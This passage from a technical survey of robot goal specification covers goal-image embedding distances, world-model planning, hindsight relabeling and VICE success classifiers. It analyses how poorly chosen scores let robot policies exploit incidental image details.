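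Ma and colleagues tested the score unusually directly. They searched for good sequences of actions in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera views, and tried each candidate in the simulator itself, so no errors came from a learned prediction of what the actions would do. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks. When the search considered more candidates, VIP's success rate rose to 44%, but several of the other embeddings did worse. With those embeddings, the larger search found scenes that scored as near the goal but were no closer to completing the task, which Ma and colleagues call reward hacking. Adding computing power to make up for a poor score may therefore make the robot less successful.

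The camera view mattered here too. VIP's reward correlated highly with a hand-written reward in at least one of the three camera views for 8 of the 12 tasks, and in none of the views for the other four.

On a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues used VIP to give more weight to the most productive moments in about 20 demonstrations per task. Compared with imitating the same demonstrations without the weights, this raised the success rate from 50% to 100% for closing a drawer, from 50% to 90% for pushing a bottle, from 10% to 60% for placing a toy melon and from 20% to 90% for folding a towel. A version of VIP trained only on those demonstrations failed every time, so the method evidently needs the large collection of human video to learn a usable distance.

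### Planning towards a goal image

Many recent systems use the distance to a goal image to choose actions directly, as *RoboJEPA* does. Such systems predict future embeddings with a network called a *world model*. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, use a cost with the following form:

*C* = ‖*ẑ*_T − *z*_g‖²

where *ẑ*_T is the predicted embedding after the last planned action and *z*_g is the embedding of the goal image. To find a cheap plan, the system samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, keeps those with the lowest cost, and samples new sequences similar to them. This is the *cross-entropy method*. After several rounds the robot carries out the beginning of the best plan, looks again, and replans.

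In simulation, DINO-WM reached the goal in 98% of attempts in a maze, 96% in a room with a wall to get around, 92% with a robot arm and 90% when pushing an object across a table. It uses embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that produces a separate list of numbers for each small patch of the image. Success at pushing was only 44% with a single list for the whole image from an older DINO network, and 20% with ResNet. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to spatial detail that a single list loses. However, the embedding also affects how well the world model predicts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from a better score.

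Comparing patches brings back part of the problem with pixels. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) gives the raw cost for another vision network as the average squared difference over 256 equally weighted patches with 1,280 numbers each. Suppose a misplaced mug changes 8 of the patches. A lighting change that affects all 256 then adds more to the cost than the mug does if it shifts each patch by more than about 18% of the distance that the mug shifts each of its 8. (This is a simplification, because these networks mix information between patches, so the mug also affects neighbouring patches.) A vision network should be less sensitive to brightness than raw pixels are, but how much less has to be measured.

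*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on real robots. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video, and its world model from under 62 hours of robot video. The distance to the goal is the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and goal embeddings, each of which contains 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers. Absolute differences give more weight than squared differences to small changes spread across the whole image. In the pixel example, the distance would be 36 for the misplaced mug and 410 for the brighter light, so the light would count about 11 times as much as the mug instead of about twice as much.

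The tests used two robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory. The arms always reached a position shown in a goal image. They grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, an existing robot policy that accepts goal images, grasped the cup in 15% of attempts and the box in none, and picked up and placed the cup in 15% and the box in 10%.

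Picking up and placing an object required three goal images: one with the object in the gripper, one with it near its destination, and one with it in place. The planner switched between them on a fixed schedule of 4, 10 and 4 steps. With only the last image, the arm would first have to move away from its final position to fetch the object, which can lower the similarity score before raising it. The planner would tend to reject that move in the tests for which Assran and colleagues report planning times, because it looked only one action ahead. The extra images solve this by deliberately making the arm's pose part of the goal, but a person has to work out and stage each one.

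Camera position also affects this system, but for a different reason than in ZeST. The model has to infer from the image which way a command will move the arm, and the robot's base is often out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked across their experiments. In one example where the correct movement was 10 cm, the cost function was lowest at about 5 cm. Replanning after every action reduces the effect of such errors, and in the three reaching tasks they plot, the gripper ended up within 4 cm of its goal.

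Work from 2026 mostly keeps the same kind of cost function. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) uses the squared distance found in DINO-WM and a later system, LeWorldModel. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes that the cross-entropy method ranks candidates only by this cost.

*UniJEPA* (2026) adds up the squared distances after every planned step instead of using only the last. Suppose one plan has squared distances of 9, 4 and 0 after its three steps, and another has 1, 1 and 1. Only the first reaches the goal. A planner that uses only the last distance chooses the first plan, but one that uses the sums, 13 and 3, chooses the second. Summing rewards plans for getting close early, even though a goal image doesn't specify how soon that should happen.

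*Progress-JEPA* (2026) argues that world models learn to predict the next few moments, while a planner needs to rank futures by their progress towards the goal. The standard way to rank them is by ordinary distance between embeddings, which was never trained for that purpose. The paper instead proposes a learned score for how compatible a predicted scene is with reaching the goal. This score matched or exceeded LeWorldModel in every environment tested. The reasoning is similar to VIP's.

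The usual tests show little about how incidental details in a goal image affect planning. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) evaluates its models on 50 fixed problems in which the goal lies 25 steps ahead of the start. Over so few steps in one simulated scene, the goal image differs from the current view mainly in things the agent can move. A high success rate on these problems doesn't show that the planner would succeed at night with a goal image taken in the morning.

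These models can record irrelevant detail even if they never have to reconstruct the image. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) says that such an encoder "only keeps what affects the next state", but its training objective doesn't guarantee this. The objective penalizes errors in predicting the next embedding, and a cupboard door that never moves is easy to predict, so the encoder can record the door without being penalized. If the door is open in the goal image and shut in the kitchen, the difference can affect the score.

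Even if an encoder did keep only what affects the next state, those features would differ from the ones the person cares about. It would keep the arm's pose, which affects almost everything that happens next but doesn't matter to the person who photographed the mug. It could lose the mug's colour, which has almost no effect on how the mug moves but matters a great deal to someone who wants the blue one.

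## Hindsight relabeling: treating whatever happened as the goal

A robot that practises with a goal image mostly fails at first, and a designer who uses a similarity score has to rank those failures. Hindsight relabeling instead changes the goal to whatever the robot achieved. If the robot was meant to push a mug 30 cm onto a coaster but moved it only 12 cm, the attempt is relabeled as a successful example of moving a mug 12 cm.

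*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of hindsight relabeling, usually called HER. The paper compares it to a hockey player learning from a shot that misses the net on the right. The player can learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

### The procedure

HER works as follows:

1. The robot attempts its goal. The software stores every step of the attempt: the state before the action, the action, the state after it, the goal and the reward. The reward is 0 if the new state achieves the goal and −1 if it doesn't.
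2. The software picks a state that the robot reached later in the same attempt, such as the last one.
3. It stores a second copy of the steps with that state as the goal.
4. It recomputes the rewards for the new goal.
5. It trains the goal-conditioned policy on both copies.

The mug attempt might produce this record:

| What the mug does | Reward if the goal is 30 cm | Reward if the goal is 12 cm |
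| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves from 0 to 5 cm | −1 | −1 |
| Moves from 5 to 12 cm | −1 | 0 |
| Stays at 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every action gets the same reward, so the robot can't tell a useful push from a useless one. The second push gets a different reward from the other actions once the goal is replaced. The substitution is legitimate because the goal influences which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions do to the mug. It requires an *off-policy* learning algorithm, which can learn from actions the robot chose for some other purpose.

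The policy takes the goal as an input, so practice at 5, 12 and 20 cm can help it reach 30 cm, even if its training data has no examples of the mug there.

### What the experiments found

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried HER on a puzzle with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 per step until the row matches a random target. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion possible rows, so an agent practically never hits the target by luck. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits, and adding HER raised that to 50.

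The main experiment tested a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target out of the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Success meant ending within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. The standard algorithm solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states produced some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, the robot solved all three tasks almost perfectly, averaged over five training runs.

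Substitute goals worked best when they were states from later in the same attempt, with four or eight substitutes per step. Only this rule solved the sliding task almost perfectly. States drawn at random from all of training worked worst.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" also tested rewards based on the distance between the object and its target. These failed on every task, with or without relabeling. The paper's explanations include that such rewards penalize the robot for moving the box the wrong way, and some of the robots did learn not to touch it. The distances came from exact positions in the simulator, so lighting and other incidental details didn't cause the failure. RIG learned with a distance reward, though, so the result applies only to the simple forms tested.

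Starting half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper helped produce the lifting result. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left this out and found that HER always failed at lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that they later managed without these starts by sometimes placing the target on the table. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2022) reports poor results from relabeling in all but the simplest environments, but calls its attempt "very naive".

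### The mapping from states to goals

HER needs a rule that turns a state into a goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues write the goal for state *s* as *m*(*s*). Each goal *g* has a test *f*_g, which returns 1 for states that achieve the goal and 0 for the rest. The only requirement on the rule is that every state *s* passes the test for *m*(*s*).

In the paper's example, the state is a point (*x*, *y*) and only *x* matters. A goal is then a single number, the test checks whether *x* equals it, and *m*(*x*, *y*) = *x*. An attempt that ends at (3, 7) is relabeled as a success at reaching *x* = 3, and so is one that ends at (3, −20). If both coordinates matter, *m* is the *identity* mapping, which returns the state unchanged. The attempt that ends at (3, 7) then counts as a success only at reaching (3, 7).

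Both mappings meet the requirement. So does a mapping that gives every state the goal "be anywhere", although a robot would learn nothing from it because every attempt would succeed. The requirement therefore doesn't determine which coordinates matter, and a person has to choose them.

In the robot experiments, the state included the angle and velocity of every joint and the position, rotation and velocity of every object. Andrychowicz and colleagues defined the goal by only three of these numbers, the coordinates of the box or puck, and accepted any position within a fixed tolerance. Relabeled goals therefore leave out the arm's pose and the box's rotation. The robot learned to move the box by a mixture of pushing and rolling, which is fine for a box but would spill a mug full of coffee.

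According to *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026), when nobody specifies which coordinates matter, the usual practice is to use the full state as the goal. Success then requires matching every coordinate, including the gripper and all velocities, even in tasks where official success depends only on the objects. The paper proposes attaching a query to each goal to select the parts that count. In one variant, the queries select from factors that a person has defined in advance, such as object position or robot pose. The tasks come from *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark that also offers versions in which its designers have already limited the goals to what the success test needs.

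### When the goal is a whole frame

No number in a camera image is labelled "mug position", so a designer can't list which numbers to keep in the goal. The usual solution is the identity mapping, which uses a frame from the attempt, unchanged, as the new goal. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that this guarantees a reward, since the robot did observe that frame.

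Suppose the robot leaves the mug at the edge of the table, knocks the spoon aside and finishes with its arm across the picture. Relabeling treats all of this as intended. The 20-feature photograph has a million possible interpretations, and the identity mapping corresponds to the one that requires all 20 features to match.

The reward can still lessen this effect. Nair and colleagues explain that RIG takes half of its relabeled goals from later frames of the same attempt and half from its generative model. It bases the reward on the distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal image, so a detail that the encoder leaves out is not part of the goal.

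The system is unlikely to ignore the arm, because the arm is large and moves in every attempt. *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020) found a trade-off between matching the arm's position and placing objects accurately in a system that plans towards goal images. The system placed objects more accurately when it was trained with a technique called negative mining. Without negative mining, it matched the arm's position more closely when an object also had to move. A person who wants the mug moved would choose the version with negative mining, but only if they knew about the trade-off.

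A single frame also doesn't show whether an object was at rest. *Learning Distance-Conditioned Object Transport for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation from a Single Motion Clip* (2026) teaches a humanoid robot to move an object over various distances using one recorded motion. Halfway through the recording, the object is where a shorter trip would end, but the recorded action is to keep going, so relabeling that moment as a goal doesn't teach the robot to stop.

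### Counting only identical observations

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) takes the identity mapping to its extreme with an *indicator reward*, which is +1 if the robot's observation is identical to the goal observation and −1 otherwise.

They chose this because false positives do more harm than false negatives. A *false positive* rewards a scene that isn't a success, so the robot keeps returning to it. A *false negative* fails to reward a real success, which slows learning, but the robot can still learn from other successes that are rewarded. They tested this by flipping rewards at random in a simulated reaching task. The robot learned even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased.

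Two camera images are almost never identical, so without relabeling the robot would almost always get −1. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the goal in 45% of the training samples with the observation right after the action, so that the two match exactly and the robot gets +1. In another 45%, the new goal is an observation from later in the attempt, so that the robot also learns about goals several steps away. The remaining 10% keep the original goal.

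Some of the −1 rewards are false negatives, for instance when a rope lies a millimetre from its place in the goal image. To catch these, the method discards a sample if the robot's estimate of its future reward is suspiciously high. In a task of 50 steps, matching the goal immediately gives a total reward of 50 and matching it one step later gives at most 48, so the cutoff is 49.

The indicator reward doesn't require anyone to choose an embedding, a distance or a similarity threshold, and it gives the robot no learned score to exploit. In a simulated task, a robot had three pushes to bring a rope into the shape shown in a goal image. The indicator reward and a reward computed from the rope's true position led to reasonable accuracy. Three rewards based on learned embeddings did not, which Lin and colleagues attribute to scenes that scored well without reaching the goal. When a real arm had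 to reach a position, the indicator reward again did about as well as one computed from the true position. Each experiment used only two random seeds.

The drawback is that the robot aims for one exact image when many would do. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the time this wastes. Suppose the nearest acceptable scene is *t* steps away, and the robot can get from any acceptable scene to any other in at most *d* steps. It can then reach the exact goal within *t* + *d* steps by going to the nearest acceptable scene and continuing from there. If *t* is 10 and *d* is 5, a robot that has learned the fastest route to the exact goal completes the task within 15 steps.

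This guarantee is useful when the acceptable scenes are close together, as with a rope that may lie slightly out of place. For the mug, the acceptable scenes include some with the spoon in the drawer, so *d* includes the time it takes to fetch the spoon. They also include scenes at night, and because the robot can't turn night into afternoon, *d* is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

The claim that there are no false positives also holds only if the observation determines the state. If the arm hides the coaster, the mug could be on the coaster or beside it and the picture would look the same.

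### A photograph the robot did not take

A goal image taken from later in an attempt shows the same room through the same camera a few seconds after the robot's current view, so the blinds nearly always match in the two images. Because the policy almost never trains on goals where the blinds differ, training doesn't determine what it will do when a person supplies a photograph from another day. It might ignore the difference, or the unfamiliar picture might disrupt its actions. VIP's training similarly doesn't determine how it will respond to differences in walls.

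The robot's arm causes a different problem. If the camera can see it, it appears in every relabeled goal, usually close to the mug it has just moved. A person who places the mug by hand may photograph it without the arm, and the robot has never trained on a goal like that.

Adding people's photographs to the training goals may not solve this. With four substitutes per step, a fifth of HER's training data keeps its original goal, and some of those goals could be photographs. But under an indicator reward, a robot given a photograph from another day would get −1 at every step no matter what it did, so it couldn't learn from such a photograph which differences are harmless.

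Andrychowicz and colleagues encountered a simpler mismatch when they moved their lifting policy from the simulator to a real robot. A separate network estimated the box's position from camera images, and because of its small errors, the robot succeeded in only two of five attempts. After they retrained the policy with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all five. The equivalent for goal images would be to vary the light, the blinds and the spoon between the current view and the goal during training, but the designer would have to think of each one.

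*RoboCat* (2023), a general-purpose robot agent, avoids much of the mismatch by using goal images for tasks that people have already performed by remote control. Other methods replace the original goal with something other than a frame, such as a sketch or a distribution over goals.

### Relabeling with reward functions

*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) relabels an attempt with a reward function instead of a final state. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a point has to reach a target, avoid an obstacle and save energy. Six numbers describe each version of the task: two for the target's position, two for the obstacle's, and two that set how much each consideration counts.

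After an attempt, the software draws a set of candidate tasks at random and calculates the reward the attempt would have earned in each. Some tasks give high rewards for almost anything, so the software picks the task on which the attempt ranks best against earlier attempts, rather than the one with the highest reward. Suppose an attempt earns 40 points on a task where 90 of 100 earlier attempts earned more, and 12 points on a task where only 5 did. The software picks the second task, because the attempt is a much better example of how to do it.

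Generalized Hindsight can recover intentions that a final state doesn't show. When the point took a curved path, HER moved the target to the end of the path but had no basis for placing the obstacle. Generalized Hindsight put the obstacle inside the curve, where it would explain the detour. Across five simulated environments, it outperformed the alternatives Li and colleagues tried, sometimes with as little as 20% of the practice.

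But someone has to write down the whole family of possible reward functions in advance, and the software must be able to calculate each one. The method also needs either a store of earlier attempts or a good estimate of how well the policy usually does on each task. If none of the reward functions in the family depends on the spoon, no relabeled task can depend on it either. If they measure the distance between whole images, the problem with incidental details returns.

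### Relabeling in words

A description can leave out most of what a frame contains. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has to walk up to an object in a 3D game. The agent can approach from many directions, so many different images show success, and no selection of pixels expresses what they have in common. The method uses a "teacher" that describes what the agent achieved. If the instruction was "Go to the armor" and the agent ended up at a blue torch, the teacher changes the goal to "Go to blue torch".

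The same scene could also fit "Reach the largest blue object". But HER assumes that each state achieves a unique goal, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out. Chan and colleagues handle this with several teachers, each giving a different description. They also found that the agent needed descriptions of goals it had *not* achieved.

With relabeling, the agent succeeded in 97% of episodes on instructions to visit two objects when a network read the instruction word by word, and in 24% when each instruction was represented by an arbitrary code. Without relabeling, the word-by-word version reached about 12%. Both relabeled versions used the teacher's descriptions, so the gap between them shows the value of representing goals as language, but it doesn't show that descriptions work better than whole frames. The teacher was a program with access to the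 game's internal data, which a camera doesn't provide.

Without such data, it is hard to find the right description, which *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) calls the central challenge of relabeling in language. The paper notes that one earlier system relied on people to label thousands of attempts. Many moments can't sensibly be described as goals, so the method in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) relabels only when it detects that the robot has interacted with an object. The end state may also not be the relevant part of an attempt, so the method in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) describes the whole route a robot took and then checks the description.

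*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about video. When too many attempts in a group fail, the model is given a video of one failure and a list of the objects in the scene, and it writes an instruction that fits what the robot did. If the robot touched no object, the model can answer "Nothing" instead. The model then judges every attempt in the group against the new instruction, and can answer that it is unsure. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the option to answer unsure made the method less effective.

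Xu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm told to put a green container in a bowl. At first, the arm often grabbed a roll of tape instead. Within 160 practice attempts, its success rate rose from 0% to 56%, compared with 22% without relabeling. The new instructions must accurately describe what the robot did. When the researchers shuffled them between groups of attempts in a simulated task of closing a microwave, success fell from 94% to 0%. The robot must also fail in varied ways, because repetitive failures leave little to describe.

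In this system, the prompt serves as *m*(*s*). It limits the model's report to which objects the gripper touched, where they went and how they ended up, in under 20 words. This excludes the light, the blinds and the arm's final pose. But the prompt also requires short, generic names, and its example shortens "akita_black_bowl_1" to "bowl". That removes the colour along with the brand, so a robot can't learn from the label to choose the black bowl over a white one.

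## Learning a reward from success examples with VICE

Unlike hindsight relabeling, which takes its goals from the robot's own attempts, a success classifier learns the goal from the person's success examples. Training the classifier also requires examples of failure, which the person hasn't supplied. The source of these failures strongly affects which features of the photographs the classifier uses to judge success.

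### A classifier trained once

The simplest method collects all the failures before the robot starts to learn. In the baseline that Fu and colleagues use, the robot first acts at random, and a neural network classifier is trained to distinguish the resulting observations from an equal number of success examples. The classifier then stays fixed while the robot trains. The reward is usually log *p*(success | *s*), where *s* is the current observation. It is 0 when the estimated probability of success is 1 and becomes more negative as that probability falls.

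A classifier can be very accurate and still make a poor reward. Suppose it wrongly accepts one failed scene in 1,000, and an untrained robot has the mug on the coaster in one frame out of 10,000. In 100,000 frames there are then about 10 real successes and 100 false ones, so about 91% of the high rewards go to failures. Training makes the robot repeat whatever earned a high reward. It might learn to hold the mug in the air between the camera and the coaster, so that the mug appears to be on the coaster in the image. The classifier would keep accepting this because it is no longer being trained.

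As the robot improves, it also reaches scenes that random movement never produced, and the classifier's output there is close to arbitrary. Singh and colleagues conclude that a fixed classifier is safe only if the failure examples it was trained on cover the entire state space, which is impossible in a kitchen.

In *PAKT*, a person steers the robot by remote control and holds down a button whenever the scene counts as success, which gives about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative frames per task. The person deliberately includes near misses, the most important failures to cover, such as a half-inserted part or a memory module touching the wrong slot. Successes and failures come from the same recordings, so the classifier can't rely much on differences in the room or the light to tell them apart, as it could if the successes were photographed one afternoon and random movements were recorded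 on another.

Larger reward models have the same weakness. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a general-purpose model for scoring robot behaviour, reports that another such model, RoboReward, often gave the top score of 5 in cluttered scenes when the robot handled something other than the target bowl. *CriticHack* (2026) used the model from *Robometer* as the reward for training a policy in a simulated drawer task, and all five training runs increased both successes and failures involving the wrong object. Five runs that instead used the simulator's own record of task completion increased success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. The task, layout and learning algorithm were the same in both sets of runs, so the difference comes from the reward.

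### Rewards as probabilities of an event

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), the method Fu and colleagues propose, keeps training the classifier while the robot learns. It starts from a different view of what a reward is. They define an event *e*_t, which equals 1 if the task is accomplished at step *t*, and set the reward to the logarithm of its probability:

*r*(*s*_t, *a*_t) = log *p*(*e*_t = 1 | *s*_t, *a*_t)

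Here *a*_t is the robot's action. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a robot that maximizes its total reward maximizes the chance that the event happens at every single step. That suits a task like balancing, but a mug has to reach its coaster only once. VICE therefore lets the designer choose between three *queries*:

- ALL: the event should happen at every step.
- AT: the event should happen at one specified step, such as the last.
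- ANY: the event should happen at least once, no matter when.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose the event has probability 0.5 at each of three steps under plan A, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 under plan B.

| Query | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALL | 0.125 | 0.009 |
| AT the third step | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ANY | 0.875 | 0.919 |

Summed rewards can't express the ANY query, so it needs its own formula for working backwards from the end of an attempt:

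*P*_t = *p*_t + (1 − *p*_t) · E[*P*_{t+1}]

Here *p*_t is the probability that the event happens at step *t*, *P*_t is the probability that it happens at step *t* or later, and E is an average over what could come next. The event either happens now, or doesn't happen now but happens later. (Fu and colleagues use the logarithm of *P*_t, which serves as the total future reward.) For plan B, *P*_t is 0.9 at the last step, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 at the second, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.919 at the first.

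The formula treats each step as a separate chance of success. If the classifier gives a scene a 10% probability of success and the robot holds still for 20 steps, the ANY probability rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This makes sense if success is a matter of luck at each step. It doesn't if the 10% expresses doubt about whether a scene like this counts at all, because waiting does nothing to resolve that doubt. (This follows from the equation and is not a behaviour that Fu and colleagues report.)

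They compared ANY with ALL on two simulated tasks, using hand-written event probabilities that fell with distance from the goal. In one task, an arm threw a block at a target. Over five trials, the average distance was nearly the same, 0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL, but the closest approach was 0.25 for ANY and 0.36 for ALL. This fits the idea behind the queries, since ALL penalizes every step away from the target and ANY requires success at only one step. But the spread was about 0.2 in both cases, so five trials are weak evidence. The other task, in which a simulated runner had to reach a position, appears to favour ANY more strongly, with a closest approach of 0.97 against 2.01. However, the average distance listed for ALL is 1.33, and the closest approach can't be larger than the average over the same attempts. Either the two columns measure different things or one of them contains an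 error.

### Training the classifier against the policy

Nobody can write down event probabilities for camera images, so VICE learns them from success examples:

1. A person supplies the examples.
2. The robot makes some attempts with its current policy.
3. The classifier trains to distinguish the examples from the observations in those attempts.
4. The policy trains on a reward computed from the classifier, using the chosen query.
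5. The process repeats from step 2.

The person needs to supply only successes, because the attempts in step 2 serve as the failures. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, compares this setup to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. In VICE, the policy takes the role of the first network and produces scenes instead of images.

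The classifier, also called the discriminator, has a fixed form:

*D*(*s*, *a*) = *p*(*s*, *a*) / ( *p*(*s*, *a*) + *π*(*a* | *s*) )

A neural network learns *p*, which should be high for observations and actions like those in the examples. The software already has *π*(*a* | *s*), the probability that the current policy would choose action *a*. Fu and colleagues adapted this form from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a method for learning from full demonstrations.

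The reward in step 4 is log *D* − log(1 − *D*). Since 1 − *D* equals *π* / (*p* + *π*), the two denominators cancel and the reward becomes log *p* − log *π*. For example, if *p* = 0.6 and *π* = 0.2, then *D* = 0.75, and both expressions give log 3, or about 1.1. The first term rewards the robot for reaching situations like the examples. The second rewards actions that the policy rarely chooses, which keeps the policy trying alternatives.

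The mathematics behind this is approximate. For *D* to compare equivalent quantities, *π* would have to include how often the policy reaches each state, as well as which action it takes there. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation leaves out changes in state frequency, and that the failures are therefore a biased sample.

The original version also requires every success example to include an action, which a photograph of a mug doesn't have. Singh and colleagues removed this requirement by filling in an action from the current policy. They also drew the failures from all stored attempts, not only the latest ones, so the robot could learn from far less practice.

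### How well it worked

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point had to navigate to a goal, using a 64 by 64 image seen from above. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 m away, using measurements of its joints and position. In Pusher, an arm had to push a cylinder to a target, using images and joint measurements. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials with the ALL query. The "true binary reward" is +1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere, so computing it requires access to the real positions.

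| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended almost as far from the goal as it had started. Under the ANY query it ended 3.93 away, further than if it had not moved. VICE did about equally well with either query, so repeatedly training the classifier evidently mattered more here than the choice of query.

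VICE also did better than the true binary reward on two of the three tasks. The binary reward gives no guidance until the robot happens to enter the goal region, whereas a classifier's output can rise gradually as the scene comes to resemble the examples. The advantage over the binary reward is fairly clear on Pusher but less so on Ant, where results with the binary reward varied enormously between trials. On Pusher, VICE also did about as well as a reward the researchers had designed by hand from the positions of the arm and the cylinder.

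Thousands of success examples are a lot to ask of a person. On a real robot arm, Singh and colleagues used 80 photographs and ten test attempts per task. The fixed classifier failed every time on all three tasks. VICE always succeeded at draping a cloth over a box, put a book on a shelf in 60% of attempts, and never got a mug onto a coaster. Singh and colleagues attribute VICE's need for many examples to overfitting, in which the classifier learns the particular photographs instead of what they have in common. Asking a person to label a few dozen of the robot's own outcomes raised the success rate to 100% on all three tasks.

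They also had to smooth the classifier's output. A neural network's output can change sharply after a small change in the image, which would leave the robot with an all-or-nothing reward. They used mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images. A blend of 70% success example and 30% failure gets the label 0.7, so the output changes more gradually between the two.

### What fresh failures repair

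When the robot holds its mug in front of the camera, VICE adds frames of this trick to the next round of training as failures. No photograph of success resembles them closely enough to offset this, so the reward for the trick falls. The robot may find another trick, which the classifier learns to reject in the same way. The designer doesn't have to anticipate any of these tricks, because the policy itself reaches the scenes where the classifier is wrong.

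This only works if the picture shows the difference, which it may not when something hides the coaster.

VICE also labels the robot's real successes as failures. This does little harm early on, when successes are rare. Later, a mug standing properly on its coaster is labelled a success in the photographs and a failure in the robot's attempts. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, analyse this problem in a closely related method that learns from demonstrations. Once the robot behaves like the demonstrator, the classifier can tell the two apart only by details such as the lighting, and may start to rely on those.

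They treat the robot's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Suppose 30% of the observations from the attempts are successes. They can then estimate the classifier's total error on the real failures without knowing which observations are failures. They take its error when every observation counts as a failure, and subtract 30% of its error when the success examples count as failures. This method outperformed a strengthened version of the older one on image-based manipulation tasks. But someone has to supply the 30% figure, and the subtraction is correct only if the robot's successes look like the person's. If the person photographed mostly open blinds and the robot often succeeds with them shut, many of those successes still count as failures.

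### Why matching the examples copies the blinds

Even a classifier with no false positives would leave a deeper problem, which lies in the objective. Fu and colleagues describe their aim as imitation: the trained model should produce samples that match the data. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, work out what the reward log *D* − log(1 − *D*) achieves when the examples are full demonstrations. With an ideal classifier, a policy trained on it minimizes the *reverse KL divergence*, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the robot produces every situation exactly as often as the examples do. *Braxlines* (2021), a toolkit for designing robot behaviour, gives the version for states without actions:

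*r*(*s*) = log *ρ*_target(*s*) − log *ρ*_π(*s*)

*ρ*_target(*s*) is how often state *s* occurs among the examples, and *ρ*_π(*s*) is how often the policy visits it. Both treat all features of the scene the same way, whether or not the task depends on them.

The following calculation for the mug example is derived from this idealized objective, not taken from a reported experiment. Suppose the person doesn't care about the blinds, but they are open in 90% of the success photographs and the robot can move them. Suppose also that the robot already puts the mug on the coaster every time, and that only the final scene of each attempt matters. If a share *q* of its attempts end with the blinds open, the reward is log(0.9/*q*) for open blinds and log(0.1/(1 − *q*)) for shut ones.

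| Attempts that end with open blinds | Reward if open | Reward if shut | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.59 | −1.61 | −0.51 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.10 | 2.30 | −0.07 |

If the blinds start open half the time, a robot that leaves them alone is in the first row. It has done everything the person wanted but can still raise its reward by opening the blinds. Its best policy is to open them in four out of five attempts that start with them shut, so that they end up open in 90% of all attempts. If it opened them more often, shut blinds would earn a higher reward than open ones. The robot therefore learns to match how often the photographer had the blinds open.

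If every photograph shows open blinds, shut blinds have a target frequency of zero and an unlimited penalty, so open blinds become a strict requirement. If the robot can't move the blinds, the requirement does much less harm because no action affects them, just as none affects constant light in a pixel comparison.

A policy that can't match the examples exactly will tend to produce their most common version. Always opening the blinds gives an average reward 0.11 below the optimum, whereas always shutting them gives one 2.30 below.

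Real systems depart from this ideal in several ways. The robot has to start with the mug somewhere else, so it can't match the photographs at every step. Moving the blinds takes time that could go into the task. The classifier may also overlook the blinds, particularly if they occupy a small part of the image. We therefore need experiments to find out how strongly VICE copies incidental details in practice. We can't tell from the experiments by Fu and colleagues, because they measure only the distance to the goal.

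A different comparison would remove the preference. Eysenbach and colleagues write the probability that a state counts as success as

*p*(*e* = 1 | *s*) = *p*_U(*s* | *e* = 1) · *p*_U(*e* = 1) / *p*_U(*s*)

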